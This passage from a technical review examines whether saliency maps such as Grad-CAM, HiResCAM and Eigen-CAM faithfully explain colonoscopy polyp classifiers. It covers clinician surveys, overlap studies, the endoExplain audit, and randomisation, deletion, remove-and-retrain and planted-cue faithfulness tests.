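Kappa can be low even when most doctors prefer the same method, although Hicks and colleagues interpret their low kappa as a lack of consensus on which method is better. If 80% of the doctors had chosen Grad-CAM for every image, two randomly chosen doctors would agree 68% of the time. That is also the agreement expected by chance from those proportions, so kappa would be about zero.

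The written comments show that many doctors expected the maps to locate lesions. One found Grad-CAM easy to understand because the red part was "mostly in the same spot as the lesion". Another complained that the red did not appear where the polyp was, and so doubted that the program could identify polyps. Hicks and colleagues object that such a map is meant to explain a prediction, not to find an object. They suspect that the preference for Grad-CAM was based more on superficial impressions than on an understanding of what the two methods convey. One respondent wanted red for disease and green for healthy tissue, although the SHAP colours show what supports or opposes the prediction.

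Some of the same researchers later gave a questionnaire to a smaller group of five experienced gastroenterologists (Storås, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*). The gastroenterologists saw Grad-CAM maps from a classifier that separates normal from abnormal images, as well as explanations based on concepts such as "polyp" and "instrument". Three of the five were positive about Grad-CAM, one had mixed feelings and one was negative.

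One gastroenterologist thought the maps were useful for checking whether the model and the clinician focus on the same area. Another warned that a model need not interpret an image as a doctor does, so a mismatch could make the doctor distrust a correct answer. Storås and colleagues add that a Grad-CAM map shows where the important region is but not what it represents. They conclude that none of the methods they tried is ready for clinical use, though developers may find them informative.

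### Expert regions in deeply invasive cancers

*Differences in regions of interest to identify deeply invasive colorectal cancers* compared Grad-CAM maps with marks that show where experts find evidence for a diagnosis. The test set contained one image of each of 82 cancers from 82 patients, so the images were independent. They were also favourable views, because the researchers picked the best of several images for each cancer. The researchers counted only the red part of each map as the model's region and calculated its IoU with the region that two experts had agreed on.

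| Cancers | Number | Median IoU | Middle half of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82 | 0.198 | 0.024 to 0.349 |
| Correctly identified | 54 | 0.213 | 0.116 to 0.364 |
| Missed | 28 | 0.070 | 0.000 to 0.275 |

The difference in IoU between the correctly identified and the missed cancers was statistically significant (p = 0.033), but the ranges overlap widely. An IoU of 0.2 is ordinary in both groups, so it is little help in judging whether a particular diagnosis is right. IoU had no clear relationship with the size, shape or location of the cancer.

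Three published examples illustrate the IoU scores. In a 15 mm cancer with an IoU of 0.219, close to the median for correct diagnoses, the experts marked the irregular centre of the lesion, while the model's region lay at its top. In a flat cancer with an IoU of 0.495, the experts' and the model's regions both lay mainly on the reddish, sunken centre. In a missed rectal cancer with an IoU of 0.011, the model's region was entirely outside the lesion, apparently on a patch of glare.

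The article is inconsistent about whether the model's or the endoscopists' regions were larger. The abstract gives a median of 165,000 pixels for the model and 300,000 for the endoscopists, but the results section gives 300,000 for the model and 168,000 for the endoscopists. Both sections report the difference as highly significant.

The contradiction does not affect the IoU, which treats the two regions alike, but it changes what a low IoU means here. The median overlap was 84,000 pixels. If the results section is right, roughly 28% of a typical highlight lay on the experts' region and covered half of it, so the maps spilled far beyond the evidence. If the abstract is right, about half of a typical highlight lay on the experts' region but covered only 28% of it, so the maps missed most of the evidence. (Dividing one median by another gives only a rough picture of a typical image.)

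The researchers left out the orange parts of the maps, which often extended far beyond the lesion, although these parts also contributed somewhat to the diagnosis. They concede that the IoU may not be meaningful without a firmer definition of the model's region. The study has no random or centre baseline, so it is unclear how much of the 0.198 arises because lesions are usually framed in the middle of the picture.

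Another problem is that every lesion in the test was a deeply invasive cancer, so the model was correct whenever its score for deep invasion was at least 0.5. Comparing correct with incorrect diagnoses therefore meant comparing high scores with low ones. A low-scoring image may contain little that the model treats as evidence of deep invasion, but rescaling still turns the highest-valued cell red, wherever it is. This alone could explain the poorer match on missed cancers.

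The comparison did not include shallower cancers. If the model wrongly calls a shallow cancer deep, its map might match the experts' marks just as well as it would for a deep cancer. A good match would then be associated with the answer "deep", whether or not that answer was correct. The researchers acknowledge that the meaning of the model's regions remains unclear without shallower cancers.

The researchers nevertheless suggest, without having tested it, that training the model to use the experts' regions could help it find more of the deep cancers. But they also consider the possibility that the model used signs that endoscopists do not, since it identified 66% of the cancers despite the low overlap.

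### The map's position and the diagnosis of small polyps

Thijssen and colleagues used many more images, which included both benign and premalignant polyps. For each of four algorithms, they tested whether their two measures were associated with a correct diagnosis: the share of the highlighted area that fell on the polyp, and the share of the polyp left uncovered.

The results are odds ratios. The odds of a correct diagnosis are the number of correct diagnoses divided by the number of wrong ones. For each additional percentage point of the highlight that fell on the polyp, the odds were multiplied by 1.013 to 1.039, depending on the algorithm. Because one percentage point is a tiny change, the table gives odds ratios for ten points, calculated by raising each original ratio to the tenth power. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

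| Algorithm | Correct diagnoses | Specificity | Odds ratio for ten more points of the highlight on the polyp | Odds ratio for ten more points of the polyp uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.3% | 58.1% | 1.14 (1.06 to 1.21) | 1.06 (1.03 to 1.10) |
| 2 | 74.1% | 54.6% | 1.28 (1.12 to 1.47) | 0.92 (0.86 to 1.00) |
| 3 | 64.8% | 56.8% | 1.45 (1.27 to 1.68) | 0.95 (0.90 to 1.01) |
| 4 | 77.2% | 40.4% | 1.47 (1.22 to 1.76) | 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04) |

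An odds ratio multiplies the odds of a correct diagnosis, not the probability. Algorithm 1 was right 79.3% of the time, which is odds of 3.83 to 1. Multiplying by 1.14 gives about 4.4 to 1, or 81.3%. Having ten more percentage points of the highlight on the polyp was therefore associated with about two more correct diagnoses per hundred. For Algorithm 3, the same calculation with its own odds ratio gives an increase from 64.8% to about 73%.

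The association held for all four algorithms, but the four results are not independent, because all four algorithms classified the same test images. Algorithms 2, 3 and 4 also use the same type of network, EfficientNet-B4, trained on different amounts of data.

The association between polyp coverage and correct diagnosis varied by algorithm. With Algorithm 1, leaving more of the polyp uncovered was associated with a correct diagnosis. Algorithm 2 showed the opposite association, but it was no longer significant after Thijssen and colleagues corrected for the number of tests (p rose from 0.044 to 0.117). Algorithms 3 and 4 showed no significant association.

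Thijssen and colleagues noticed that Algorithm 1 produced smaller highlights and suggested that it had "a more refined focus on diagnostically relevant features". That is possible, but their masks cover whole polyps, and nobody marked which features were relevant to the diagnosis. Algorithm 1 also used a different network, ResNet50, and additional pretraining on endoscopy images, either of which could have changed the size of the highlights.

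### How little the benign polyps can show

Only 28 of the 376 polyps were benign. Algorithm 1 had a specificity (the share of benign polyps it recognised) of 58.1% (confidence interval 41.7% to 74.5%) and a sensitivity (the share of premalignant polyps it recognised) of 80.6%. Labelling every polyp premalignant would have been right for 348 of the 376, or 92.6%, which is more than any of the algorithms achieved. Since that rule would be useless for deciding which polyps to leave in place, an overall accuracy of 79.3% means little in this dataset.

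The imbalance also affects the result about the maps. The published rates imply that about 96% of Algorithm 1's correct diagnoses were for images of premalignant polyps. The correct answers were therefore mostly "premalignant", much as they were mostly "deep" in the study of invasive cancers. Thijssen and colleagues included polyp type in their regression, which allows for a difference in accuracy between benign and premalignant polyps, but the regression estimated a single association between map position and correctness for both types. With 28 benign polyps, it would be hard to tell whether a highlight on the polyp is also associated with a correct answer of "benign".

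Thijssen and colleagues explain that their dataset had few benign polyps because they collected polyps prospectively to reflect clinical practice, where endoscopists remove hyperplastic polyps less often. They also warn that the regression may be overfitted, that the study lacks external validation, and that the association may not hold for better-performing algorithms.

### Why the association is not evidence of reasoning

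Even a reliable association would not show that the algorithms diagnosed the polyps from what the maps highlighted, because something else could affect both the map's position and the diagnosis. A likely candidate is how much of the image the polyp fills. In a close-up, more of any highlight will fall on the polyp by chance, and the algorithm has more detail to work with. Thijssen and colleagues adjusted for the polyp's size in millimetres, but a 4 mm polyp can fill the image or take up a tiny part of it, depending on how close the endoscope is.

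A hypothetical set of 1,000 images, half of them close-ups and half distant views, shows how this could produce the association. In the close-ups, the highlight falls on the polyp 90% of the time and the diagnosis is correct 90% of the time. In the distant views, the figures are 40% and 60%. Within each group, the highlight's position is unrelated to whether the diagnosis is correct.

| Images | On the polyp, correct | On the polyp, wrong | Off the polyp, correct | Off the polyp, wrong |
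|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close-ups | 405 | 45 | 45 | 5 |
| Distant views | 120 | 80 | 180 | 120 |
| All | 525 | 125 | 225 | 125 |

Over all the images, the diagnosis is correct in 81% of cases when the highlight is on the polyp and in 64% when it is not, an odds ratio of 2.33. But the diagnosis is correct for 90% of close-ups and 60% of distant views, whether or not the highlight is on the polyp. The highlight's position predicts accuracy over all the images only because it indicates whether an image is a close-up or a distant view.

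Blur and poor light could act in the same way, but Thijssen and colleagues say it is still unknown whether they make the maps less accurate. Algorithm 1's odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.8 times as high on images from Olympus equipment as on images from Fujifilm equipment, after adjustment for the other factors. The regression included the camera brand but no measure of image quality.

A map could still be a useful warning sign without explaining the diagnosis. If errors are more common when the highlight is off the polyp, an endoscopist can treat those diagnoses with more caution, whatever the cause. But classifiers already produce a score that can serve as a warning, and the regression did not include it. The study therefore cannot show whether the map would help an endoscopist judge the risk of error better than the score alone.

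### The advice to reposition the endoscope

Thijssen and colleagues suggest that an endoscopist could reposition the endoscope and take a new image if the saliency map mostly highlights the surrounding tissue. This is plausible, because a closer or sharper view may well improve the diagnosis, but the study did not test it. The researchers analysed only images that endoscopists had already recorded.

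The same data could provide a better test, because one of the hospitals supplied up to nine images per polyp. Researchers could check whether the same polyp was diagnosed correctly more often in the images with better-placed highlights. This would rule out differences between polyps as the explanation, but not differences between images in sharpness or camera distance. A trial could then compare repositioning the endoscope based on the saliency map with repositioning it based on the classifier's score or the endoscopist's own judgement.

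A well-placed highlight could also reassure an endoscopist too much. When Algorithm 1 labelled a polyp benign, it was right only 15% of the time. If the published association applied equally to these answers, a rise of 50 percentage points in the share of the highlight on the polyp would multiply the odds of a correct answer by 1.013⁵⁰, or about 1.9. The chance that the polyp was benign would then rise from 15% to about 25%, and an endoscopist who left it in place would still be wrong about three times out of four. The 15% would be higher in a group of patients with more benign polyps, but the calculation shows that a diagnosis can remain unreliable even when the highlight is well placed. Thijssen and colleagues write that trust should not rest merely on an accurate heatmap, and that researchers must first evaluate the algorithm's performance thoroughly.

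## One model, five maps: the endoExplain audit

Applying several saliency methods to the same classifier and pictures shows how much of an agreement score comes from the method. In June, Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco (2026) made a first comparison of this kind in *Beyond Confidence in AI-Assisted Colonoscopy*, with four methods and 150 polyp pictures. Mean IoU with the outlines was 0.44 for Eigen-CAM and 0.06 for Grad-CAM++. In July they published a larger version, *endoExplain*, with five methods, 1,000 pictures, nine trained networks and baselines that contain no information about the model.

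### How the audit works

HyperKvasir has outlines for 1,000 polyp images, and the July audit kept all of those images out of training. In June, Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco had checked only that the training images and the outlined images shared no filenames. But the same image can appear in both HyperKvasir's labelled and outlined collections, so in July they compared the files' contents.

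The stricter separation seems to have left only 19 ordinary polyps in the training set and three in the validation set. The rest of the training polyps were the dyed, lifted ones, whereas the 1,000 audit pictures show ordinary polyps.

Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco trained three network architectures three times each, using a different random seed each time, which gave nine checkpoints (saved states of trained networks). Most of the results come from one EfficientNet-B0 checkpoint, selected on the validation set. They computed all five maps for every picture and added two baselines: a map of random values and a fixed blob in the centre.

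The endoExplain audit examined whether maps peak on the polyp more often when the classifier's score is high. A high score was at least 0.90 after temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a constant so that the probabilities fit the validation data better. Those data included only three ordinary polyps, so a score of 0.90 for an ordinary polyp does not mean a 90% chance that the classifier is right. Of the 1,000 polyps, 172 reached the threshold.

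### Where the maps peaked

The table shows how often each map's highest point missed the polyp, and the mean IoU between the polyp and the top 20% of the map's pixels. The figures for the 828 lower-scoring pictures follow from the other two groups by subtraction.

| Map | Missed, 172 high scores | Missed, other 828 | Missed, all 1,000 | IoU, 172 high scores | IoU, all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
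| Grad-CAM | 50.6% | 81.8% | 76.4% | 0.219 | 0.126 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 62.2% | 83.2% | 79.6% | 0.169 | 0.130 |
| XGrad-CAM | 54.7% | 75.8% | 72.2% | 0.202 | 0.134 |
| HiResCAM | 5.8% | 47.3% | 40.2% | 0.350 | 0.219 |
| Eigen-CAM | 4.1% | 54.0% | 45.4% | 0.452 | 0.269 |
| Centre baseline | 47.1% | 52.9% | 51.9% | 0.283 | 0.253 |
| Random map | 82.6% | 83.3% | 83.2% | 0.084 | 0.083 |

The classifier and its scores are the same for all five methods. A researcher who computed only Grad-CAM maps would report that the peak missed half of the polyps the classifier scored highly, and might suspect that the classifier relied on a shortcut. With HiResCAM or Eigen-CAM, the same researcher would report that the peak was nearly always on the polyp.

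Grad-CAM did no better than the centre baseline on the high-scoring pictures. The 95% confidence intervals for their miss rates overlap widely (43.0% to 58.1% for Grad-CAM and 39.5% to 54.7% for the baseline), and the baseline had a clearly higher IoU. HiResCAM missed on 10 of the 172 pictures and Eigen-CAM on 7, which is too small a difference to rank them by miss rate, but Eigen-CAM covered the polyps better.

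On the 828 lower-scoring pictures, Grad-CAM's peak missed the polyp almost as often as a random map's did. A likely reason is that a low-scoring picture contains little evidence for "polyp", but rescaling still turns some cell red. Polyp size does not explain the difference from the 172 high-scoring pictures. Random maps had 15.4% of their total value on the polyp both for those 172 and for all 1,000, so polyps filled about the same share of the picture in both sets.

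That reason does not apply to Eigen-CAM, which ignores the class score. Yet its peak missed 4% of the high-scoring polyps and 54% of the others, so high scores tended to occur with strong activation on the polyp. This is mild evidence that the polyp contributed to those scores, although a clear, well-lit view could have produced both the activation and the score.

Over all 1,000 pictures, the best method depended on the measure. HiResCAM had the lowest miss rate, but its IoU was below that of the centre baseline. Eigen-CAM was the only method with a higher IoU than the baseline, by just 0.016.

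Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco decline to pick a best method based on overlap. As Draelos and Carin point out, ranking methods by IoU assumes that the classifier uses the object, but saliency maps are meant to help find out whether it does.

### Polyp size and position

Among the high-scoring pictures, the centre baseline's peak missed 18.5% of the large polyps and 76.1% of the small ones. HiResCAM missed 9.3% of the large polyps, 2.8% of the medium ones and 6.5% of the small ones. These percentages fit 5 misses among 54 large polyps, 2 among 72 medium ones and 3 among 46 small ones, so the differences between sizes could easily be chance. At least in this group, HiResCAM's low miss rate did not depend on polyps being large enough to hit by accident.

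Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco also fitted a regression that adjusts for the polyp's size, its distance from the centre and the classifier's score. HiResCAM's odds of missing were 0.058 times those of Grad-CAM, and Eigen-CAM's were 0.040 times. The unadjusted miss rates give almost the same ratios, as expected, because every method was tested on the same polyps. A difference in size or framing therefore cannot favour one method as it could if each study used its own images.

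Overall, the odds of a miss still rose by about half for each 0.10 increase in the study's measure of distance from the centre. After adjustment, larger polyps had slightly higher odds of a miss, the opposite of the pattern for the centre baseline. Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco warn against reading these associations as causal.

### Nine checkpoints instead of one

The next table gives the lowest and highest miss rates across the nine checkpoints. One column uses the same 172 pictures for every checkpoint. The other uses the pictures that each checkpoint scored at 0.90 or more, which ranged from 38 to 356 pictures depending on the checkpoint.

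| Method | Main checkpoint | All nine, same 172 pictures | All nine, own high-scoring pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 50.6% | 10.5% to 93.0% | 6.6% to 97.4% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 62.2% | 13.4% to 98.3% | 11.1% to 97.0% |
| XGrad-CAM | 54.7% | 20.3% to 59.9% | 17.7% to 60.2% |
| HiResCAM | 5.8% | 2.3% to 65.7% | 0.0% to 94.7% |
| Eigen-CAM | 4.1% | 4.1% to 25.0% | 0.0% to 21.6% |

Grad-CAM's miss rate on the same images ranged from about 10% to more than 90%, depending on the trained network. HiResCAM's varied almost as much. Both leading methods did well on the main checkpoint compared with their results on the others. HiResCAM's miss rate there, 5.8%, is near the bottom of its range, and Eigen-CAM's, 4.1%, is the lowest of its nine values.

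The 172 pictures somewhat favour the main checkpoint, because it scored them all highly. Another checkpoint may have given some of them low scores, and low-scoring pictures tend to have worse maps. But evaluating each checkpoint on its own high-scoring pictures does not narrow the ranges much, and for HiResCAM it widens them. Some of the extreme values may come from very small groups. For example, 94.7% and 97.4% match 36 and 37 misses out of 38.

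Eigen-CAM was the most stable method on the shared pictures. Its maps don't use the final layer's weights, which removes one source of variation between training runs. This stability is little evidence that the maps explain the score.

A miss rate is therefore specific to one combination of method and trained network. Most colonoscopy papers report maps from a single checkpoint, and the ranges here suggest that a second training run could have produced quite different maps.

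### Three outside datasets

Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco then applied the main checkpoint, without further training, to three other collections of outlined polyps: PolypGen, PolypDB and ETIS. The table includes HyperKvasir for comparison.

| Dataset | Pictures | Scored at least 0.90 | Mean IoU, worst to best method | Centre baseline IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperKvasir | 1,000 | 17% | 0.126 to 0.269 | 0.253 |
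| PolypGen | 1,410 | 24% | 0.088 to 0.162 | 0.146 |
| PolypDB | 3,934 | 19% | 0.101 to 0.195 | 0.182 |
| ETIS | 193 | 8% | 0.056 to 0.109 | – |

IoU was lower on all three outside datasets, but the centre baseline's IoU fell too. That baseline is a fixed blob, so only the size and position of the polyps affect its score. The lower IoU therefore doesn't by itself show that the maps fail on unfamiliar images. The best method's IoU was 1.06 times the baseline's on HyperKvasir, 1.11 times on PolypGen and 1.07 times on PolypDB. Relative to the baseline, the best maps did about as well on PolypGen and PolypDB as on HyperKvasir, but they were not much better than the blob on any of these datasets.

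Only 16 ETIS pictures reached a score of 0.90, too few to rank the methods reliably on high-scoring pictures. None of the three datasets came with comparable polyp-free pictures, so these results don't show how often the classifier raises false alarms outside HyperKvasir.

### Blanking the highlighted pixels

All the results so far compare a map with an outline. Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco also ran a deletion test. They replaced the 20% of image pixels that scored highest in each map with the average image value, then ran the classifier again. They recorded how far the logit fell (the score for "polyp" before it is converted to a probability). As a control, they did the same with an equal number of randomly chosen pixels, 20 times per image.

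| Pixels blanked | Mean fall, 172 high scores | Mean fall, all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.906 | 0.562 |
| Eigen-CAM | 1.687 | −0.192 |
| HiResCAM | 1.657 | 0.321 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.798 | −0.359 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.672 | −0.370 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.518 | −0.600 |

In the high-scoring pictures, random blanking (first row) lowered the score more than blanking the pixels that any of the five methods highlighted. Blanking the highlighted pixels lowered the score for all five methods, and most for the two whose peaks were usually on the polyp. These falls show only that the classifier responds to damage in a fifth of the picture, wherever the damage is. A fall supports a map only if it is larger than the fall from a suitable control.

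The confidence intervals for Eigen-CAM and HiResCAM overlap with the interval for random blanking, so these two methods may have done as well as chance. The other three did clearly worse.

The highlighted regions may still have mattered, because random blanking does a different kind of damage. In a picture 224 pixels wide, blanking one square of 100 by 100 pixels creates an edge 400 pixels long, where blank pixels meet untouched ones. Blanking the same number of individual pixels at random creates about 32,000 such contacts, 80 times as many, and puts speckle over every part of the picture, including the polyp. A classifier that relies on fine texture could lose its evidence everywhere at once. A fairer control would blank a patch of the same shape in a different place, for example by using the map from another picture.

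For four of the five methods, blanking the highlighted pixels raised the average score across all 1,000 pictures. The highlighted region may have contained evidence against a polyp, or the grey patch may have looked like something the classifier associates with polyps. Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco count a rise as a failure of the map on this test, but say it does not prove that the classifier never used the region. They note that blanking can create unnatural borders and change the picture's texture.

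Overlap and deletion also ranked the methods differently. Eigen-CAM had the highest IoU over all 1,000 pictures, but blanking the areas it highlighted raised the model's score. HiResCAM was the only method for which blanking the highlighted areas lowered the score, but random blanking lowered it more.

### How far the results reach

The audit's most serious limitation is the classifier's training. The classifier gave a high score to only 17% of the ordinary polyps in the audit, and its maps may be erratic because it never learned such polyps properly. In a classifier trained on thousands of them, Grad-CAM might peak on the polyp far more often, and the five methods might agree more closely. The audit shows that changing only the method can change the miss rate by more than 50 percentage points, but it doesn't estimate how large the difference is in a typical polyp classifier, let alone in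 a commercial system.

The lack of patient identifiers matters less for the main comparison. If the pictures came in groups of three frames per polyp, with a correlation of 0.5 between frames, the correct intervals would be about 1.4 times as wide. The miss rates would still be far apart, at about 40% to 61% for Grad-CAM and 1% to 11% for HiResCAM. Small differences, such as the one between Grad-CAM and the centre baseline, were already within the margin of error. Without identifiers, pictures of one patient may also have ended up in both the training set and the audit. Comparing file contents would not reveal this, because two frames of the same polyp are different files.

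### The unexplained gap between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM

Grad-CAM missed 87 of the 172 high-scoring polyps and HiResCAM missed 10, so the two maps must have peaked in different places in at least 77 pictures. But the peaks must coincide if the chosen layer feeds only average pooling and one linear layer, as the derivation for such networks showed. So either the network applies further non-linear processing after the chosen layer, or the software introduced a difference when it computed the maps.

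The problem also appears outside the main checkpoint. In another checkpoint, Grad-CAM missed 93.0% of the shared pictures, while HiResCAM missed no more than 65.7% in any checkpoint.

EfficientNet-B0 has several places that a reader could call its last block. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.efficientnet* defines a widely available version of the network, and Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco cite the library it belongs to. In this version, seven stages of larger blocks come first. After them comes a short closing step with a convolution, a normalisation and a non-linear function called SiLU. Only then do average pooling and the linear layer follow. (There is also a dropout layer, which has no effect once training is over.)

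The choice of layer decides whether the maps can differ:

- After SiLU, at the end of the closing step, Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM and HiResCAM must give the same map.
- At the closing convolution, before SiLU, the gradients vary between cells and the maps can differ.
- At the last of the larger blocks, a convolution and SiLU still follow, so the maps can differ here too.

SiLU makes the gradients vary because its slope depends on its input. It multiplies a number x by 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so its slope is about 1.09 at x = 3, 0.5 at x = 0 and −0.09 at x = −3. A pattern's gradient can therefore be strong in one cell and slightly negative in another, and Grad-CAM averages over these differences.

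The July version identifies the layer only as "the final convolutional block". In June, Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco described it as "the last spatial feature block exposed by the classification backbone", which could mean either the closing step or the last of the larger blocks. Software defaults do not settle which one they used. pytorch-grad-cam's *Introduction*, which documents an open-source library that can compute all five kinds of map, tells users to choose the layer themselves and lists common choices for several networks, but none for EfficientNet. The library also averages the maps if a user passes it several layers, which is one way an implementation can produce different peaks, but the cause of the gap remains unknown.

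How to interpret HiResCAM's low miss rate depends on which layer the maps came from. If they came from before SiLU or from an earlier block, the proof that HiResCAM is faithful does not apply, and its closer match with the outlines is not evidence that it describes the classifier better than Grad-CAM does. The proof would apply to maps taken after SiLU. Draelos and Carin argue that IoU is then informative about the model, because a low value means that the classifier's score came largely from outside the object. At that layer, Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM and HiResCAM would have the same miss rate for this classifier, which could be close to 6%, close to 50% or some other value.

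## Testing whether a map reports what the model used

Researchers can test a saliency map without a physician by altering the network, the image or the training data and checking whether the map responds as it should. A physician's outline cannot settle which of several conflicting maps shows what the classifier used, because the outline would be the same whatever the classifier relied on.

### Randomising the network

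A network's weights contain everything it has learned, so replacing them with random numbers destroys its ability to recognise polyps. A map that explains the network's output should then change a great deal. If the map barely changes, it cannot show what the network learned.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised the layers one after another, starting at the output, and compared each new map with the original. In another version, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. Grad-CAM passed, as did the plain gradient of the score with respect to each pixel. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed when the weights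 did. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model. In a colonoscopy image, such a filter would often trace the rim of the polyp.

The result of a randomisation test can depend on how researchers compare the maps. On the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as similar to their originals as Guided Backpropagation's maps did to theirs. A bird remained visible in an Integrated Gradients map after several stages of randomisation, although the ranking of the map's positive and negative values no longer correlated with the original ranking.

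In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) applied the test to eight methods on chest X-rays. A method passed if its map from the fully randomised network resembled the original map no more than the maps of two different X-rays usually resemble each other. Five methods failed for collapsed lungs and two for pneumonia. Grad-CAM passed both times. XRAI, which builds its map from whole regions, failed both times, even though it matched the marked abnormalities best. It was the only method that located them significantly better than a fixed map made by averaging the marks on other X-rays.

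Guided Backpropagation passed on both X-ray tasks, although it had failed on photographs. This may be partly because each method had its own threshold, which is easier to meet when a method's maps look alike for every X-ray.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the task also affects the result. If a picture contains a single centred object, even an untrained network may respond mainly to that object. Maps from the trained and untrained networks would then look alike even if the method had no fault. Many polyp pictures are like this. When Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the trained network had to ignore part of the picture, Guided Backpropagation passed the test.

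Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise two further objections. One is that the test favours noisy methods, because two unrelated noise maps have almost no similarity and so pass easily. The other is that randomising from the output downwards leaves the early layers intact at first. If those layers don't respond to a patch of plain background, no later layer can depend on it, so a correct map stays blank there before and after the later layers are randomised. They also found that Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient when they covered parts of the picture and measured the effect on the output, which reverses the ranking from randomisation.

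Researchers still use the test, but more cautiously. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of the criticism by Binder and colleagues. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that one method's maps kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after randomising a network's last three layers, and treats the test as one diagnostic among several. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for a map to count as an explanation.

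Eigen-CAM ignores the class score, so randomising the final linear layer makes the classifier's scores meaningless but leaves the map unchanged. Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco list parameter randomisation as future work. They trained one classifier on shuffled labels, but only to check their training procedure.

### Deleting and restoring pixels

The endoExplain audit blanked all the highlighted pixels at once, but deletion tests often blank them in steps. An insertion test starts from a blurred or empty picture and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. If the map is faithful, the score should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion.

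However, images with blanked-out regions are unlike anything in the training data, so a drop in the model's score may come from the images being unfamiliar rather than from the loss of evidence. This may have happened with random blanking in the endoExplain audit.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) blanked a random 90% of the pixels in everyday photographs. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on photographs with the same share of pixels missing reached 63.5%. The blanked photographs therefore still contained most of the useful information, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on images like these.

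One test is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". Researchers blank the pixels that a map ranks highest in every training and test picture, train a new network from scratch, and measure its accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better map. By this measure, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random choice of pixels. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy versions of a map, clearly did better. Grad-CAM was not tested.

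The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a different network from the one the map explains, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a polyp classifier relies entirely on blue dye, and its map correctly highlights the dye. ROAR blanks the dye in every picture and trains a new classifier, which learns to recognise the polyps instead. Accuracy hardly falls, so the correct map gets a poor score.

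A demonstration by Hooker and colleagues shows the same difference. They created data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until the informative features began to disappear. They count this in favour of retraining. But all 16 features shared a source of noise, so the original model could use the uninformative ones to cancel noise in the others. Deletion without retraining arguably showed correctly what that model used, while ROAR correctly showed where the data held information.

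*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) identifies another problem, caused by the retraining itself. For example, if the label is whether an object is on the left or the right of the picture, a good map highlights the object, so ROAR blanks it. The new network can then infer the label from the position of the blank patch, so accuracy stays high and the good map again scores badly.

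Rong and colleagues express this in terms of mutual information, I, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the shape and position of the removed area, and x′ the picture after the removal. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side is the information the altered picture gives about the class, which limits the accuracy a new network can reach. On the right, I(x′; C | M) is what the picture adds once the shape of the removed area is known, and I(M; C) is what the shape gives by itself. The subtracted term, I(M; C | x′), is what the shape would add to the altered picture. In the left-or-right task, the class carries one bit of information. If the blank patch is visible, the terms are 0 + 1 − 0, and the network can still find the answer. If the removed area can't be located from the altered picture, they are 0 + 1 − 1, and the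 leak disappears.

Their method, ROAD ("remove and debias"), is therefore designed to hide the removed area by filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. With this filling, saliency methods ranked much the same whether Rong and colleagues removed the most or the least important pixels first. They could also skip the retraining, which cut computation by up to 99%.

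Filling a masked region from neighbouring pixels suits colonoscopy better than covering it with a grey patch, since filling tends to replace a polyp with something like smooth bowel lining. The pixels around a dyed polyp are blue, though, so filling would spread that colour over the polyp, and a classifier that relied on dye might give the altered image a higher score.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD are persistently biased towards blurry maps. This bias could improve the scores of Grad-CAM's smooth maps for a reason unrelated to the classifier.

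### Planting a cue

All these tests lack a known right answer. Researchers can create one by training a network to depend on a mark they choose. In colonoscopy, they could paste a small grey square into the corner of every premalignant training picture and leave the benign ones unchanged. They would then add the square to new pictures, or remove it, to confirm that the score depends on the square and not the polyp. If it does, a faithful map has to highlight the square.

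Yona and Greenfeld used a similar design. In one task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to pictures of handwritten digits. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition, both to 99% accuracy, so the correct map for a given picture depended on the network. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object. In another task, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The trained network's map concentrated on the espresso, while an untrained network's map covered both. They illustrate these results with example maps and do not report how often the methods succeeded.

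*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), a more recent experiment with a controlled shortcut, compares ways of training networks with guidance on where their maps should highlight. How closely a network's maps matched the human reference did not reliably indicate how much the network relied on the shortcut.

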